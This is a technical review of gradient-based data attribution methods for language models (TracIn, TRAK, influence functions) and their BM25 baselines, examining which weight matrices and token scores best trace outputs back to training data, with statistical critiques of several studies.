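Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built such a test for facts. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a language model with 580 million weights, on Wikipedia sentences with a name or other key phrase blanked out. They picked facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and treated the training sentences stating those facts as the true sources. Each query is a standard sentence with the answer left blank, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___".

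Scoring all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too long, so each query had a shortlist to score. It contained every true source, the top 100 results from the keyword search BM25, 100 examples with the same answer as the query and 100 random ones. The shortlist favours gradient methods over BM25, because it leaves out most of the wrong examples that a gradient method could have ranked above a true source but includes the ones BM25 ranked highest.

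Akyürek and colleagues computed TracIn, with cosine similarity, from various subsets of layers. The word embeddings alone gave the best ranking, ahead of all the layers together, which agrees with what Yeh and colleagues found for classifiers. But two details weaken this comparison. Akyürek and colleagues normalised each weight matrix's gradient separately and then added the results, so a small, noisy matrix counted as much as the whole embedding table in the all-layers score. A single cosine over all the weights might have done better or worse. The comparison also used facts that the model had learned during pretraining, on a corpus that includes all of Wikipedia, so many other pages could have taught it the same facts.

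Even with the best layers, TracIn did worse than BM25, a keyword search method. On the facts learned in fine-tuning, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776, while TracIn scored 0.486 with gradients from the fine-tuning run and 0.624 with gradients from pretraining. The pretraining gradients probably worked better because of what Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. Once a model has learned a fact, its error on that fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

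TracIn beat BM25 on made-up facts, reversing their order on Wikipedia. Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities and gave each several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that a query and its source often shared few words. TracIn put a true source first for every query, while BM25 scored 0.877. Shared names therefore explain part of BM25's lead on Wikipedia, and they may also explain why the embeddings did so well there. For the query about Mishal Husain, TracIn ranked sentences about two other people called Husain second and third. The published layer comparison covers only the Wikipedia sentences, so it doesn't show whether the embeddings would still win without shared names.

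Short candidate lists can also hide how badly a score performs. Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on a list with 300 wrong candidates per query and got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, which fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences. A choice of weights could likewise look harmless on a short list but fail in a full search.

Gradient methods can beat keyword search on real facts. Bao and colleagues turned the benchmark's queries into ordinary questions and used an influence function that traces a fine-tuned model's answers back to pretraining data. With small damping, it beat the keyword search method BM25. They used both attention and MLP weights in this test and reported no MLP-only version.

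### Looking for the original of a paraphrase

Hinterleitner and colleagues compared individual weight matrices much more thoroughly. They used AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT, a model with 1.2 billion weights, and 988 of its fine-tuning examples, each a prompt with a response. The model has 113 matrices, seven in each of its 16 layers plus the embedding table.

The experiment used two sets of queries. For the first, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased both the prompt and the response. For the second, it paraphrased only the prompt, and the fine-tuned model wrote a new response. Each query had five candidates, chosen by BM25 for similar wording and always including the original. Each candidate was scored by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's, and a query counted as a success if the original ranked first. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

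The figures for attention and MLP matrices are averages over the 16 layers, with each matrix used alone.

| Weights scored | Paraphrased response | Model's own response |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gate | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| MLP up | 99.1% | 24.7% |
| MLP down | 99.3% | 23.5% |
| Attention query | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Attention output | 99.2% | 24.5% |
| Attention key | 91.6% | 20.8% |
| Attention value | 98.0% | 19.8% |
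| Word embeddings | 99.3% | 23.1% |
| All 113 matrices | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Best greedy subset | 99.8% | about 36% |

With paraphrased responses, almost any weight matrix is enough to find the original, so the task is too easy to show which weights matter. The full gradient failed to find the original for only seven queries. Four of those contained instructions such as "translate into English". In one example from Hinterleitner and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini carried out the translation instead of paraphrasing the request.

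With the model's own responses, nearly every score fails to find the known source. The remaining differences between types of matrix don't depend on size. An attention query matrix, with 4.2 million weights, did slightly better on average than the embedding table, with 103 million. Nor do the differences depend on whether the weights are attention or MLP weights. The attention query and output matrices did about as well as the MLP matrices, so an MLP-only score would leave out two of the five most useful types.

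The table doesn't show how well an MLP-only score would do, since that score would combine all 48 MLP matrices. Hinterleitner and colleagues had everything they needed to calculate it.

### How the greedy search works

Storing the full gradients of the 988 originals and their paraphrases would take about 9.3 TB, so Hinterleitner and colleagues stored only dot products. For each query-candidate pair, they saved the dot product of the two gradients on each matrix, about 560,000 numbers in total. For each matrix, they also saved each gradient's dot product with itself, which is its squared length.

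The stored dot products and squared lengths are enough to reconstruct the cosine similarity for any set of matrices. For one paraphrase and its original, the dot products were 2.129 on the embeddings and 0.083 on the first layer's query matrix. For the same paraphrase and a wrong candidate, they were −0.083 and −0.011. Adding across the two matrices gives 2.212 for the original and −0.094 for the wrong candidate. Each candidate's squared lengths add in the same way, and dividing its total dot product by the square root of its total squared length gives the score used to rank it.

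The greedy search then builds up a set:

1. It measures retrieval accuracy with each of the 113 matrices alone and keeps the best one.
2. It tries adding each of the remaining 112 and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.
3. It continues until every matrix is in the set, and the researchers look for the point where accuracy peaked.

The search takes 6,441 accuracy measurements, but each needs only additions and divisions. Computing the dot products took about four hours and the search a few minutes, whereas the random projections took over 900 hours. The search can miss the best combination because it never removes a matrix it has added.

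In both settings, accuracy peaked with a small set of matrices, then declined towards the full gradient's result as more were added. Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that the less informative matrices dilute the signal from the better ones.

### Does a small subset really beat the full gradient?

I don't think the result shows this for paraphrased responses. The gain from 99.3% to 99.8% is five queries out of 988, and some of the queries that the full gradient missed were faulty paraphrases. The search also chose the matrices by their accuracy on the same queries used to score it, so it could gain a few by luck.

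The same problem affects the 36% figure for the model's own responses, but there the gap is much larger. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n queries is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The full gradient's 21.8% on 988 queries has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The subset leads by about 14 points. Both methods were tested on the same queries, so the standard error of that lead depends on how often both succeeded on the same query, but it can't exceed 2.4 points. Chance would be a very poor explanation for the lead if the researchers had fixed the subset in advance.

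The matrix wasn't chosen in advance, and picking the best of 113 inflates the result. If every matrix's score came from independent random guessing, the best would still be expected to score about 23%. Adding more matrices because they help on the same queries would raise that figure further.

Single matrices scored from about 18% to 33%. A score of 33% is ten standard errors above guessing, far too high for even the luckiest of 113 uninformative matrices, so some individual matrices do beat the full gradient at this task. The further rise from 33% to 36% is small enough that selection could account for all of it, so there is little evidence that combining matrices helped. Choosing the subset on half the queries and testing it on the other half would settle this, and would take minutes with the stored dot products.

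#### The full gradient had no curvature correction

The full gradient might also have done better with a different formula. Hinterleitner and colleagues used plain cosine similarity, in which a matrix with large gradients can outweigh the others. The same matrix might not outweigh them in an EK-FAC score.

Hinterleitner and colleagues also measured how closely each matrix's scores followed those of the full gradient. For the model's own responses, the average similarity was 0.62 for value matrices, which were the worst at finding the original, and 0.30 for query matrices, which were among the best. The full gradient may therefore give too much weight to some of the least useful matrices. A curvature correction or learned weights could reduce this problem without leaving any matrix out.

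#### Irrelevant tokens can hide the source too

Noise may also come from the text rather than the weights. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-weight model learned 50 made-up functions, each of which returns one made-up token whatever the input. When the training data contained 50 documents teaching each function, along with distracting text, a plain dot product of gradients found only 1% of the right documents.

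Yu and colleagues then changed how they scored the tokens in each document, while keeping the same weights. Usually, the gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident of it. If p is the probability the model gives the correct token, then

$$\text{usual gradient}=(1-p)\times\text{log-odds gradient}$$

A token that the model predicts with 99% probability contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact. Switching to log-odds gradients raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 35%. Adding a second change, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised it to 100%.

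The responses in the OLMo experiment had a median length of 369 tokens, so something similar could have happened there. A few matrices may have done better than the full gradient because irrelevant tokens affected them less. If so, correcting the token scores might make the full gradient useful again and change which subset works best.

### A matching source or a causal one

*TRAK* defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact, but the benchmark checks for texts that express the fact. These can be different documents.

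In an example from Bao and colleagues, a 3-billion-weight model wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score says that they are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie was made in Japan in the 19th century. A test that looks for a document stating the model's answer would count this attribution as a failure. But the article also mentions Chinese restaurants, so it could still have taught the model to connect fortune cookies with China. Nobody retrained the model without the article, so we can't tell whether it did. Chang and colleagues likewise found that many influential passages don't state the fact but strengthen the model's expectations about common names or about the kind of answer a question needs. They also found that for larger models and models trained on more text, influential passages were more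 likely to state the fact.

In the paraphrase test, GPT-4o-mini wrote the query, not the model being studied. Hinterleitner and colleagues defend the test as a necessary condition, because a paraphrase should change the weights in much the same way as its original. If a score can't find the original among similar texts, it can't be trusted to measure influence. The argument is reasonable for actual paraphrases, but almost every matrix passes that test.

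The argument is much weaker for the model's own responses, where the matrices do differ. A new response to a similar prompt may have little in common with the one in the training data. The model was also trained on 1.3 trillion pretraining tokens and several fine-tuning datasets besides these 988 examples. If it learned from biology pages how to answer questions about brain cells, the one fine-tuning example about them may have had almost no effect on its answer. A perfectly accurate influence score might then rank that example no better than chance, so 21.8% could be the right result. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the broader point that open-ended text can combine facts, style and structure that don't come from any single training example.

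Invented facts make the source more certain, because the model can't have learned them in pretraining. But documents that don't state the fact can still affect the answer. Yu and colleagues' distractors have the same wording as the queries and end in the same answer token, but they describe a different function. The benchmark counts them as wrong, although training on them could make that token more likely after that wording. If it does, a score that ranks them highly is partly right. Also, if 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may hardly change the answer, yet the benchmark counts all 50 as sources.

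Yu and colleagues also tested their changes by retraining, using the Wikipedia facts from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark. They deleted the top-ranked documents and measured how far the model's accuracy on the facts fell. Log-odds gradients increased the drop for all three methods they tried, from 8% to 40% for TRAK. So a change that helped to find matching documents also helped to find causal ones. But counting only the top ten tokens, which had made a big difference on the invented functions, changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. The comparison is loose because the data were different, but it shows why better retrieval isn't enough to recommend a subset of weights. Hinterleitner and colleagues didn't test their subset by retraining.

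### Why the middle layers did badly

When the model wrote its own responses, matrices in the early layers were best at finding the original, those in the middle layers were worst, and those in the late layers were slightly better than the middle ones. Vitel and Chhabra had found middle layers among the best for filtering out wrong labels.

The two tasks need different information. Finding the original means picking one text out of five with similar wording, so details such as names and exact phrases are useful, and early and late layers are closest to the actual words. Exact words matter less for finding a wrong label, which requires detecting that an example teaches the wrong relation between a sentence and its category. Grosse and colleagues found that the middle layers of their model gave the most abstract matches, which would help with finding wrong labels but hurt with finding the original.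 The success of word embeddings in fact tracing also fits this explanation, since those queries depend heavily on names.

The same reversal occurs with value matrices. They were the worst matrix type for finding the original here, but using the value adapters identified the most wrong labels in Vitel and Chhabra's experiments.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies differ in more than the task. Vitel and Chhabra mainly scored adapters and combined the results over many validation examples, whereas Hinterleitner and colleagues scored the original weights for one query at a time. Small dips between neighbouring layers may also be noise, since the standard error for each matrix is over a point. Running both tasks on the same model, with the same weights and formula, would show whether the task changes which layers work best.
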